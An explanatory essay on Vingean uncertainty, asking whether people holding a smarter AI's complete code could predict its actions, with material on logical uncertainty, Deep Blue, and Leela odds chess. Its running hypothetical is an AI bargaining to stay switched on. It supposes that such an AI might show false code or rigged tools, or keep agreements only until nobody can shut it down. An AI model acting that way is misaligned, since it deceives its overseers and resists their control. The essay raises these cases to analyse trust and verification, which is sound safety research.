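# Vingean uncertainty: predicting a smarter agent from its own code

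## What it means to read an agent's code

Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict what a more intelligent agent will do while being more confident about the outcome. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict minds smarter than their own. The idea is based on Vinge's Principle, the claim that in domains too complex for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one's exact moves. This matters in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people want, because anyone who builds or bargains with a smarter system has to decide whether to trust it without knowing in advance what it will do.

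People are hard to predict partly because nobody can look inside another person's head. The owner of a computer program, however, can copy it and hand it over. Can a reader who has the complete program work out what it will do, even when the program is more capable than the reader?

Suppose a superintelligent system, one smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, asks people to leave it switched on and promises them something in return. They have no reason to take its word, so the system offers them its source code so they can see whether it will keep the agreement.

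The essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a similar case. An AI that people could still shut down asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence. In exchange, it promises to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future humans would consider wonderful. It may also offer them tools for analysing its "inscrutable parameters". The essay's writers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, think humans should refuse, because they cannot tell an AI that will honour the deal from one that will later decide the deal was foolish. Nor can they tell whether the tools are real. The writers think the bargain could be rescued if humans were able to look at the young AI and work out how the superintelligence it becomes would make its choices.

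People more hopeful about such deals face the same obstacle. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the things humans might buy from an AI by when humans could verify that they had received them. They can probably check evidence that the AI's goals conflict with theirs as soon as the AI hands it over, but they can probably check a promise not to seize power only after the AI has kept or broken it, which may be too late. Reading the AI's code looks like a way to check such a promise beforehand.

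These discussions mix two worries. One is deception, since the AI might show false code or supply rigged tools. The other is that people might be unable to predict what the AI will do even from accurate code. Studying the second worry separately requires assuming that the code is complete and accurate, and that it is the code the AI runs. In practice, someone would have to establish by observation that the AI runs this code, as a reply to *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out.

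These are generous assumptions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read one another before they act, and notes that in most settings of practical interest a party has only partial access. It can query a deployed model but not inspect its internals, or it knows little more than which company made the model. The paper represents what a party learns about a program as a probability distribution over all the programs it might be facing. Under full transparency, the distribution puts probability 1 on the actual program. Under no transparency, the distribution is the same whatever the program is. The people in the disclosure case have full transparency, so if they still cannot foresee the program's actions, the cause is not uncertainty about which program they face.

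The agent is the more capable system, and the reader is the less capable party that has the agent's code. The reader may have its own computers.

### Code, weights, inputs and actions

In ordinary software, the code is text that programmers wrote. The leading AI systems are neural networks, and the programmers' text is the smaller part of them. It specifies a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, but leaves many of the multipliers blank. Training fills in these numbers, called weights, by gradually adjusting them until the system's outputs score well. Someone who had the programmers' text without the weights would know very little about how the system behaves. So "code" has to mean everything that determines how the agent turns inputs into actions: the program, the weights, and any surrounding software that feeds the network its inputs and carries out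 its outputs. Duclaux and colleagues use the word "program" at least as broadly, to cover software, model weights, and even a company's bylaws.

An input is whatever reaches the agent from outside, such as a typed message or a camera image. An action is what the agent puts out in response. With C for the code and x for the input, one can write

a = run(C, x),

where a is the action that comes out when a computer runs C on x. An agent that acts many times and remembers needs a little more. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a standard model in which each action is a function of everything that has passed between the agent and its environment up to that point: all the earlier actions, observations and rewards. The x in the formula then stands for the whole history, and the action at each step becomes part of the history for the next.

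A program is deterministic if the same code on the same input always gives the same action. Many language models pick each next word partly at random, but the computer usually generates the random draws from a starting number, called the seed. If the seed is counted as part of the input, such a model is deterministic too. A reader without the seed can still work out the probability of each action from the code.

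Even if an agent learns or rewrites itself, the code in the reader's hands and the agent's inputs together determine what it does. The young AI in the bargain would be a very different system by the time its promise came due, but the procedure by which it changes is part of the code it starts with. Its later versions therefore follow from that code and the inputs it receives along the way.

### Why knowing the code is not knowing the action

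An agent's code can settle what the agent will do without someone who reads the code knowing what that is. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the difference with a box that has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption with levers that tip buckets that release springs. Somebody who doesn't know which machine is in the box will be unsure where the ball comes out. But a reasoner can know exactly which machine it is and still be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to follow through.

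Standard probability theory has no place for this second kind of doubt. Write P(m) for the probability that the box holds machine m, and call the two exits left and right. Then

P(left) = Σ P(m) · L(m),

where the sum runs over all the machines that might be in the box, and L(m) is 1 if machine m sends the ball left and 0 if it sends the ball right. While several machines are possible, P(left) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Once the reasoner knows that the machine is m\*, every other term drops out and P(left) = L(m\*), which is either 0 or 1. All doubt about the ball has gone. But it has gone only because the formula treats L(m\*) as a number the reasoner already has, and to get that number somebody must trace the ball through the machine.

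A reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is *logically omniscient*, and the standard theory assumes that all reasoners are like this. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows which button presses in a given game will produce which pictures. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she reasons about, is smaller than it, and cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of it. A reader of the agent's code may well have room to store the code but, like Emmy, cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows.

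A reasoner without omniscience has *logical uncertainty*, which means it doesn't know everything that follows from the facts it already has, because it lacks the computation to work it out. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on the subject by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one that can reason as though it knows a programming language and a program "without knowing what the program outputs".

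*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts uncertainty about what a known program will do with the more familiar kind of uncertainty, such as not knowing how a tossed coin landed. Thinking won't reveal how the coin landed, so one has to look. The paper's other example is a program that spends a long but finite time searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers. A person can know exactly how this program works and still be unsure whether the search will succeed. In this case thinking does help, because the person can change their mind about the program by reasoning, without observing anything new.

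This difference matters for the disclosure case. The agent has already handed over everything, so the reader can't ask it for more information, as it could if its ignorance were like ignorance of the coin. The reader still has to work out what the file implies. The remaining questions are how much work that takes and whether the reader can do less of it than the agent itself does.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about what the program will do before it has any proof. Soares and Fallenstein pose this problem for a box that drops a ball through one of two exits. They show how to write a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if the ball drops into the top chute, and then ask what probability a limited reasoner should give that sentence. The exercise is odd because one of the exits is logically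 impossible, and the reasoner, not knowing which, must give some probability to an impossible outcome.

The method that Garrabrant and colleagues propose works like a stock market. Each sentence has a price, which serves as its probability, and the prices move while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. No trader who risks a limited amount, and whose computing time grows only polynomially (roughly, at a moderate rate), can make unlimited profits by buying and selling sentences. This is a serious answer to the question of how to be unsure about a known program, but it helps the people in the bargain less than they might hope, because ruling out unlimited profits constrains prices only in the long run. It does not ensure that the price of a particular sentence, such as "the agent keeps the agreement", will be a good estimate on the day they have to decide.

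Logical uncertainty is easy to confuse with a simpler obstacle, people's inability to interpret weights. Levine calls current AI illegible because even the engineers who design a system often cannot understand its thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky refers to "giant inscrutable matrices" and adds that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is more optimistic, observing that AI systems are in principle completely inspectable because running one can produce a perfect log of every internal state.

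Both views can be right. A log of every state falls short of an understanding of the states, and somebody has to run the system to produce the log. But suppose that interpretability, the research into what goes on inside neural networks, succeeds completely and gives the reader a tidy program in which every line makes sense. The program may well be quicker to trace than the network's raw numbers, but the reader would still have to trace it, just as with a Rube Goldberg machine in which every lever makes sense.

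### Four things a reader might want to know

So far "what the agent will do" has meant a single action on a single input. A reader might also want to predict the agent's whole course of action, the outcome, or a property that holds of every action. These differ in whether the code is enough to predict them and in how much work the prediction takes. A toy program illustrates this. It starts with a whole number, here 27, and halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1.

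The next number is easy to work out, because 27 is odd and so 82 follows. The full sequence is harder to predict. It climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, and someone looking at the rule has no obvious way to find that out except by doing the steps. The ending is easier to guess. People have tried the rule from enormous numbers of starting points and have seen it come down to 1, so one could bet that 27 will too without working anything out.

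Some facts hold for every step at once. After the first step, no number in the run is a multiple of 3, because three times a whole number, plus one, always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and halving an even number that is not a multiple of 3 never produces one that is. This argument holds whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a billion.

Each of these gets harder with a real agent, for different reasons. The next action is one computation on one known input, but that computation may be a very long deliberation. Working out a single action can then take the reader as much computation as the toy program's entire run, or vastly more.

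Predicting an agent's whole course of action requires knowing its inputs, which its code does not contain. What the agent does today affects what it sees tomorrow, so a reader who wants to predict its behavior over ten years must either know ten years of inputs or allow for every sequence of inputs that might arrive. Even with only ten possible inputs at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences.

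The people in the bargain care most about the outcome, which is whether they get what the agent promised. That depends on the world as well as on the agent. MIRI's essay stresses that an AI's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown domain before they have their real consequences. In its example, people in the thirteenth century who are shown the correct design for an air conditioner will not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they do not know. Their ignorance is like not knowing how a coin will land, and computing on the design alone would not remove it. But the outcome can also be easier to predict than the actions. Someone who knows what an agent wants and how good it is at getting it may expect it to succeed without knowing how.

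A reader might want to establish that the agent never moves money out of a certain account, which doesn't require knowing which of the permitted actions it will take. Soares and Fallenstein think that program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a stated requirement, could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They think an artificial general running an entire war is a different problem, because a general has far more autonomy and can come up with clever strategies nobody expected. *If Anyone Builds It* is more sceptical. It says there is no known theorem that one could prove about an AI interacting with an unknown environment and that would also mean, informally, that the AI is going to be great for everyone. Readers whose agreement covers only a few things the agent must never do could manage with a theorem that guarantees much less.

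## Why a weaker player cannot foretell a stronger player's moves

The argument that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do began as a difficulty in writing fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, then in his last year of high school, wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee that gets the device first. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and planned to write "the important story", with a human hero, once the first one had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought "Bookworm, Run!".

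Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a superhuman character. He describes the result in a passage that opens *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI. John Campbell's letter of rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone ..." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also came to think that the problem went beyond fiction. A bright person like Mark Twain could predict television, he wrote, but a dog never could, and people trying to imagine a world with greater intelligences are in the dog's position.

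Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the lesson as Vinge's Law, which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how a much smarter character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. Yudkowsky says authors can cheat a little by planting something useful a few chapters before the hero needs it, choosing only puzzles the hero can solve, and decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven noticed that an author can spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds. This makes the character faster than the author, but Niven still found it very hard to write superhumanly intelligent characters. Someone who has an agent's code might be in the same position, with months to work out what the agent decides in seconds.

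### The copying argument

Vinge's Principle applies the rule to real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* supports it with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a person can name the exact move Deep Blue would make in every position that comes up in a game.
2. Anyone who can name a chess move can play it.
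3. Anyone who always plays the move Deep Blue would play is as good at chess as Deep Blue.
4. This person is worse at chess than Deep Blue.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the person plays as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts premise 4. At least one premise must therefore be false, and Yudkowsky concludes that no weaker player can predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky reach the same conclusion in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by considering Deep Blue's programmers. Suppose they had typed in a good move for every possible position. There are far too many positions for this, but even then Deep Blue could not have made stronger moves than they could. They weren't world champions, so it would not have beaten Kasparov. To build a machine that could beat him, they had to give up knowing what it would do in a particular position. They had written the code, but they could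 not work out its moves in their heads.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only predictions that someone makes within a player's time limit. A person who takes a year to work out Deep Blue's next move has still predicted it, but can't use the prediction in a real game because the clock would run out first.

It also rules out only predictions that a person makes without a machine. Suppose a weak player secretly consults a computer running Deep Blue's program. This player can predict every move and play as well as Deep Blue. There is no contradiction, because premise 4 was only about the player, not the player and the computer together. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he says the creator of a superhuman chess program gives up predicting its moves "without machine aid". A commenter on the article asks whether a person could also do all of the program's computations on paper.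 This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million possible moves a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. Someone who evaluated one move a second, day and night, would need more than six years to evaluate as many moves as Deep Blue did in one second.

Premise 2 also depends on the fact that anyone can move a chess piece. In some other activities, the action is harder to carry out than to choose. A spectator may know exactly what a weightlifter is about to do and still be unable to lift the bar. Likewise, a person might predict that an AI will copy itself onto ten thousand computers without being able to do the same. The copying argument applies only where the skill lies in choosing the action, so it gives no reason to think actions like these are unpredictable.

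The most important condition in premise 1 is that it covers every position. Predicting Deep Blue's move in only some positions does not make anyone a champion. When a king is in check and there is only one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can predict the move with certainty. A beginner can also guess correctly by luck. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a position with 20 legal moves, where someone who has no idea what Deep Blue will do can give each move a probability of 5%. These probabilities are well calibrated, and a blind guess will be right one time in twenty.

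Strictly, the argument shows only that in some position the weaker player would predict a worse move than Deep Blue's. If the wrong guesses were always as good as the real moves, a person could play them and do as well as Deep Blue without being able to predict it. The argument doesn't establish how many bad guesses there must be.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that a weak player can guess Kasparov's next move only by looking for the best move he himself can find. He would do the same for an ordinary grandmaster, so in any given position his guess would be the same for either player. His forecasts depend on his own skill at chess and don't change when the player he is watching gets stronger.

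The people weighing the AI's promise in the earlier example only need to know whether it will keep the agreement. Knowing this would not let them do anything superhuman, so the copying argument does not show that they can't predict it. The argument does apply to details, such as the exact words the AI would use in a negotiation or the design of a machine it would build, because anyone who could predict those could use them.

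### Games with a ceiling

Premise 4 requires Deep Blue to be the better player, but in some games nobody can play much better than a careful beginner. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than six thousand possible positions, and people have worked out the best play in all of them. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* points out that even a superintelligent computer could not find a new strategy that beats someone who already plays perfectly, because none exists. A person who predicts the computer's moves and copies them will play as well as the computer, but the person could already play that well without copying.

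Even in tic-tac-toe, someone who knows only that a program never makes a mistake can't tell where it will open, because the first player can start on any of the nine squares and still be sure of at least a draw. This uncertainty has nothing to do with how smart the program is, and the code would show how it picks between equally good moves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will never fully control advanced AI, but he makes an exception for this case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he calls it trivial to verify an unchanging tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

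Vinge's Principle therefore applies only to what writers on the subject call *rich* domains, though they disagree somewhat about what the word means. The article *Rich domain* defines richness relative to the reader's own intelligence. It requires both that the reader cannot search through all the best strategies, because there are too many and they are too irregular, and that the reader cannot easily use the domain's known workings to rule anything out for certain. AISafety.info requires only one of these conditions.

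Nobody can search all the strategies in chess, but its rules are completely known and make some things impossible. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. *Rich domain* gives a scale from tic-tac-toe to the real world, and places chess played strictly by its rules second from the bottom. If a domain had to meet both conditions, chess would arguably not be rich, and Vinge's Principle would not cover its own standard example. The looser definition makes more sense here, because a weaker player who can't find the best moves alone will have trouble copying a better player, however well both know the rules.

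According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a domain is rich if more computing power brings better results. A domain can be difficult without being rich. For example, a combination lock that gives no hint when a guess is close may be very hard to open, but a cleverer agent has no better method than trying one number after another.

A simple game can also become rich if a player can act outside its rules. The same article mentions tic-tac-toe against a human opponent, whom a player might distract or bribe. The exception for simple games is therefore little help to people bargaining with a superintelligence, because any promise it made would concern the real world, which is rich on either definition.

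Failing to predict an agent is weak evidence that the agent is smarter. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by looking for strategies where they have difficulty looking. A grandmaster may have no idea which blunder a beginner will make next.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to turn the principle into a theorem. He claims to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, the person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can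 accurately predict its decisions.

This version applies the copying argument outside chess but omits the conditions it needs. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, yet anyone with a pencil and enough patience can predict what it will display. Without its conditions, the argument would imply that this is impossible, because a person who could predict the display could give the same answers and would therefore be as good at arithmetic as the calculator. The reasoning fails because the calculator is better at giving answers quickly, which the person with the pencil cannot do.

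The proof about superintelligence has the same gap. A person could make the same decisions as the system a thousand years late, or read them off another computer, without being as smart as the system. The proof also requires decisions where being smarter helps. Anyone can predict a superintelligence's move in tic-tac-toe when only one square is left, even though it is smarter than any person.

With these conditions restored, the proof, like the copying argument, shows that a person without machines, in the time the system takes, will fail to predict some of the system's decisions in a rich domain. It doesn't show that someone with the system's code and some computers will fail. Yampolskiy's statement of the result assumes that the person knows the system's goals, and the proof doesn't use the code.

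Some of Yampolskiy's own remarks support this. He says that unpredictability still allows statistical predictions that are better than random. He also quotes Nick Bostrom, who thinks a superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a large fraction of the speed of light. This prediction concerns an outcome and could well be right, but nobody could learn from it how to build the spacecraft, so it doesn't conflict with the copying argument.

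Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much a prediction has to change once the action is known. For a reader who gave probability p to the move that a player then makes, the surprise in bits is

S = log₂(1/p).

He adds a rule of thumb that the surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but this can't be right in general for single moves. Someone who assigns equal probability to each of 20 legal moves will get a surprise of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, however smart the player is, because the player has to pick one of the 20.

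### Getting some of the moves right

Since a weaker reader can predict some of the moves, one might ask how far this goes towards predicting a whole game. Suppose the reader is right about 60% of a program's moves. The number is only for illustration. Suppose also that the program makes 40 moves in a game, that the reader sees each reply by the opponent as it comes, and that being right about one move makes the reader neither more nor less likely to be right about the next. The reader will get 24 moves right on average, which sounds respectable. But the probability of getting all 40 right is

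0.6⁴⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in a billion. On average the reader will get only one and a half moves right before the first mistake.

Even a reader who predicts 90% of the moves correctly will get the whole game right only about once in 68 attempts. For a 50% chance, the reader would have to predict more than 98% of them correctly. These figures assume that the reader is given the opponent's moves. A reader who had to write down the game before it began would have to predict those as well, and after the first mistake would probably be describing positions that never occur.

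The figure of one in a billion depends heavily on treating the moves as independent, which they aren't in real chess. One capture may force the next three moves, and a reader who has understood a plan may predict a long run of moves correctly. At one extreme, the reader gets every move right in 60% of games and every move wrong in the rest. The average per move is still 60%, but so is the chance of predicting a whole game. At the other extreme, the wrong predictions are spread out so that every game contains at least one, and the chance is zero. The success rate for single moves is therefore a poor guide to whole games unless one also knows how the wrong predictions cluster.

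A reader with a computer may not need the calculation. Running the code correctly on the right inputs gives every move with certainty, so the probability of predicting all 40 moves is 1. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before it has gone through it. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system will do harm, they argue, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. That would contradict their assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

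Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the assumption by appealing to intuition and say they can't derive it from first principles. Even if it is true, the argument is only about predictors simpler than the system, because those are the ones the system could be sure it can use. They accept that an outside observer who knew enough about a person's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they think this would take much more computation than the person's own deliberation.

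The principle alone, then, does not rule out that a reader with the agent's code and enough computing power could predict its choices. Whether the reader can do so depends on how much computation the prediction takes.

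## Expecting the outcome without knowing the moves

A weak chess player playing Deep Blue has little idea where it will move its pieces, but he can be fairly sure that he will lose. This is Vingean uncertainty, which Arbital defines as people becoming less confident of a program's exact actions and more confident of the final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent. Someone waiting for a lottery draw can't predict the numbers either, but doesn't become more confident about the result.

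The moves get harder to predict because a stronger opponent chooses them for consequences that a weak player hasn't worked out, so they differ more often from the best move he can find. A beginner who blunders a lot would also play different moves, so the most predictable opponent is probably one of about his own strength. The result gets easier to predict because "Deep Blue wins" covers a vast number of final positions, and a skilled player can reach one of them from many starting points and against many replies. A forecaster doesn't need to know which one it will be. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that believing Kasparov is better than another grandmaster means giving more probability to the final positions in which Kasparov has won.

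The same essay has an example without an opponent. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. Yudkowsky compares this with a coin that turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out which side will be up after a hundred minutes without stepping through each one, but the same rule also gives the answer for every minute in between, whereas the visitor can predict only the end of the journey.

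### RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that a forecast of a game's result doesn't follow from forecasts of the individual moves. On each turn, the reader assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The reader's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the reader's forecast for the result of the game is very different.

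Suppose that in every position the reader gives a total of 10% to moves that in fact lose against a good opponent. The figure is only for illustration. The chance that RandomBlue avoids all such moves for 40 turns is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. More likely than not, it will have made a losing move by its seventh turn. The moves really are independent here, because RandomBlue makes a fresh draw each time. The reader still expects Deep Blue to win.

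RandomBlue is only as good as the forecasts it draws from. If the reader put 1% on losing moves instead of 10%, RandomBlue would avoid them for 40 turns in about two games out of three. If the reader gave every legal move the same probability, RandomBlue would play legal moves at random. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a version in which Yudkowsky forecasts Kasparov's moves. A commenter there imagines Kasparov supplying the forecasts himself, and expects the resulting player to be extremely strong.

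Other commenters object to Yudkowsky's remark that the randomised player will sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov never would. If Yudkowsky is certain that Kasparov would never make a move, they say, he should give it a probability of zero, and then the randomised player will never make it either. They are right about moves the forecaster can recognise as dreadful. But a forecaster who is weak at chess will also give some probability to moves that look reasonable but lose for reasons he hasn't found, so the randomised player will sometimes make them.

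This is where logical uncertainty comes in. Whether a move loses follows from the rules of chess and the position on the board, so a logically omniscient reader would know exactly which moves lose. For such a reader,

P(Deep Blue plays a losing move) = Σ P(m),

where the sum runs over the losing moves m. If the sum came to 10%, the reader would have to expect Deep Blue to play losing moves as often as RandomBlue. A real reader can believe that Deep Blue hardly ever plays a losing move and still give 10% to moves that lose, because the reader can't tell which probabilities to add up.

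A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov's game with a pinball machine. Anyone who knows the probability of each bounce can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result of his game. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns more generally against treating the output of a deterministic computation as a random event, which it says earlier models of limited reasoners tended to do. A reader who made this mistake about Deep Blue would think of it as RandomBlue and expect it to lose to any good player.

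### Good surprises and bad ones

The two players also differ in what the reader should conclude from an unexpected move. Suppose move A gives a 60% chance of winning. Move B looks like a mistake that leaves only a 20% chance, but the reader thinks there is one chance in ten that it begins a winning combination, in which case it gives a 95% chance. These chances of winning all assume good play afterwards. The reader believes Deep Blue will find out whether the combination works and choose the better move, and so gives a 90% probability to Deep Blue playing A and 10% to it playing B.

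Before Deep Blue moves, the reader puts its winning chances at

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%.

If it then plays B, the combination must work, and its chances rise to 95%. RandomBlue also plays B one time in ten, but its draw has nothing to do with whether the combination works. After it plays B, its position is worth only

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%,

compared with about 57% before the draw. The reader had given the move the same probability in both cases, but it is good news about Deep Blue and bad news about RandomBlue.

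A strong player's surprising move isn't always good news about its chances. Suppose instead that the reader is sure B gives a 20% chance but suspects that A has a hidden flaw. If Deep Blue plays B, the reader learns that the flaw is real and that 20% is the best Deep Blue can get. Arbital's argument that surprising moves are mostly good news works better when there are many alternatives. An unexpected move has to be better than all of them, and it is usually easier to believe that the reader underestimated one move than that they overestimated all the others.

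The reader also needs a reason to think the player is competent. As another commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* points out, an opponent who moves at random also makes surprising moves, and each one makes the other player more confident of winning. The relevant standard comes from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to a reader if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the reader can think of. The article says an ordinary person should regard a modern chess program this way, but it doesn't rule out that a human might find a better move.

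Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. Someone watching the older program might notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires, and could use that habit to predict its moves. An ordinary player can find no such habit in the newer program, and can explain its moves only by saying that they probably lead to a win.

*Vingean Agency*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same kind of inference with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and he knows she wants cheese. When she turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob came to know more than Alice, or could work out the consequences of his beliefs better than she can, he would no longer need to treat her choices as evidence. Similarly, a reader who has worked through all of an agent's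 code can predict its actions directly, without inferring anything from how skilled it is.

### A skilled player in a bad position

To be confident of reaching the airport, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to do it. Yudkowsky adds that the visitor needn't know where in the city they are starting from, but this is true only if the airport is within reach. If the flight leaves in five minutes and the airport is an hour away, the friend's skill won't help. To predict an outcome, then, a reader must know the agent's goal and have reason to think that the agent is competent in the domain and can reach the goal from where it starts.

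Starting positions matter a great deal to the people in the bargain, because the AI makes its offer while they can still switch it off. Arbital suggests that a strongly superhuman AI could win a conflict despite a great material disadvantage, much as a superhuman Go program might beat the best human player after giving them a two-stone head start. Chess games at odds, where the stronger side starts with a piece missing, give some evidence about how far skill can make up for a bad position.

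Several people outside the main Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its neural-network chess program for games in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which the program started without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 from FIDE, the international chess federation, so they were strong players but mostly well below grandmaster level. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at the speed of blitz chess, which gives each side only a few minutes. The program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The human players had to be very precise to win. By one computer measure of accuracy, none of them won with a score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

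The human player's thinking time makes a large difference. At the same handicap in blitz games, mostly with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, the program won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. At the slower speed, the Jerusalem report estimates that the program would only break even against a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. If the missing piece is a knight, the estimate is about 2600, but the evidence for that figure is weaker because the Jerusalem event included only two games at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang played 14 games against the program at knight odds. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move, and won one and drew three of the other four.

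A still larger handicap is to give up a queen for the opponent's knight, a position in which a player would normally resign. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for any strong titled player who could win more blitz games than they lost against the program from this position. Titled players played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won more than he lost, 20 to 14.

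The program does this partly by not playing the moves that would be best against a perfect opponent. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, keeping up the tension matters more in odds chess, and the program often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances, for example by sacrificing a couple of pawns. These sacrifices would look like mistakes by the standards of ordinary chess.

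A player who is a rook down should lose against perfect play, so the program wins these games only because people make errors. Its chances of winning therefore depend on the opponent and the clock as well as the position. For the people in the bargain, an advantage that looks decisive may likewise not be enough, especially if they have to act quickly. The games don't show how large an advantage would be enough outside chess. Leela's odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025, so people can estimate what a rook is worth against a given opponent. Nobody has a comparable record for conflicts between people and a superintelligence.

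### What the goal leaves open

Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. The weights of a neural network contain no line that states a goal, so a reader may have to infer the goal from behaviour. According to Arbital, some predictions are possible even without knowing the goal. Someone who found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. If an agent's past actions all led to the same simple result, one might also infer that this result was its goal and expect its future actions to lead to it too.

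The second inference is risky for the people in the bargain. An AI that has kept every small agreement while people could switch it off might care about keeping agreements, or might only care about staying switched on. Its behaviour so far would be the same in both cases. The two goals lead to different behaviour once nobody can switch it off, which is when the promise in the bargain falls due.

Even someone who knows the agent's exact goal may learn little from expecting the agent to achieve it. If we know only that Deep Blue will win, we can't tell whether it will still have its queen at the end, or whether the game will last 30 moves or 70. The visitor can expect to reach the airport without knowing whether the friend will break the speed limit. The goal neither requires nor rules out these side effects, and an outcome in the real world has an enormous number of them.

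The terms of an agreement can be among these side effects. Let G be the event that the agent achieves its goal, and T the event that it keeps the agreement. Then

P(T) = P(T | G) · P(G) + P(T | not G) · P(not G).

If the reader is 99% sure that the agent will achieve its goal, then P(T), the probability that it keeps the agreement, is within one percentage point of P(T | G), the probability that it keeps the agreement given that it achieves its goal. But P(T | G) can be anything from 0 to 1. Confidence in the agent's success helps the reader predict whether it will keep the agreement only if keeping it is part of the goal, or if the reader knows whether keeping it helps the agent reach the goal.

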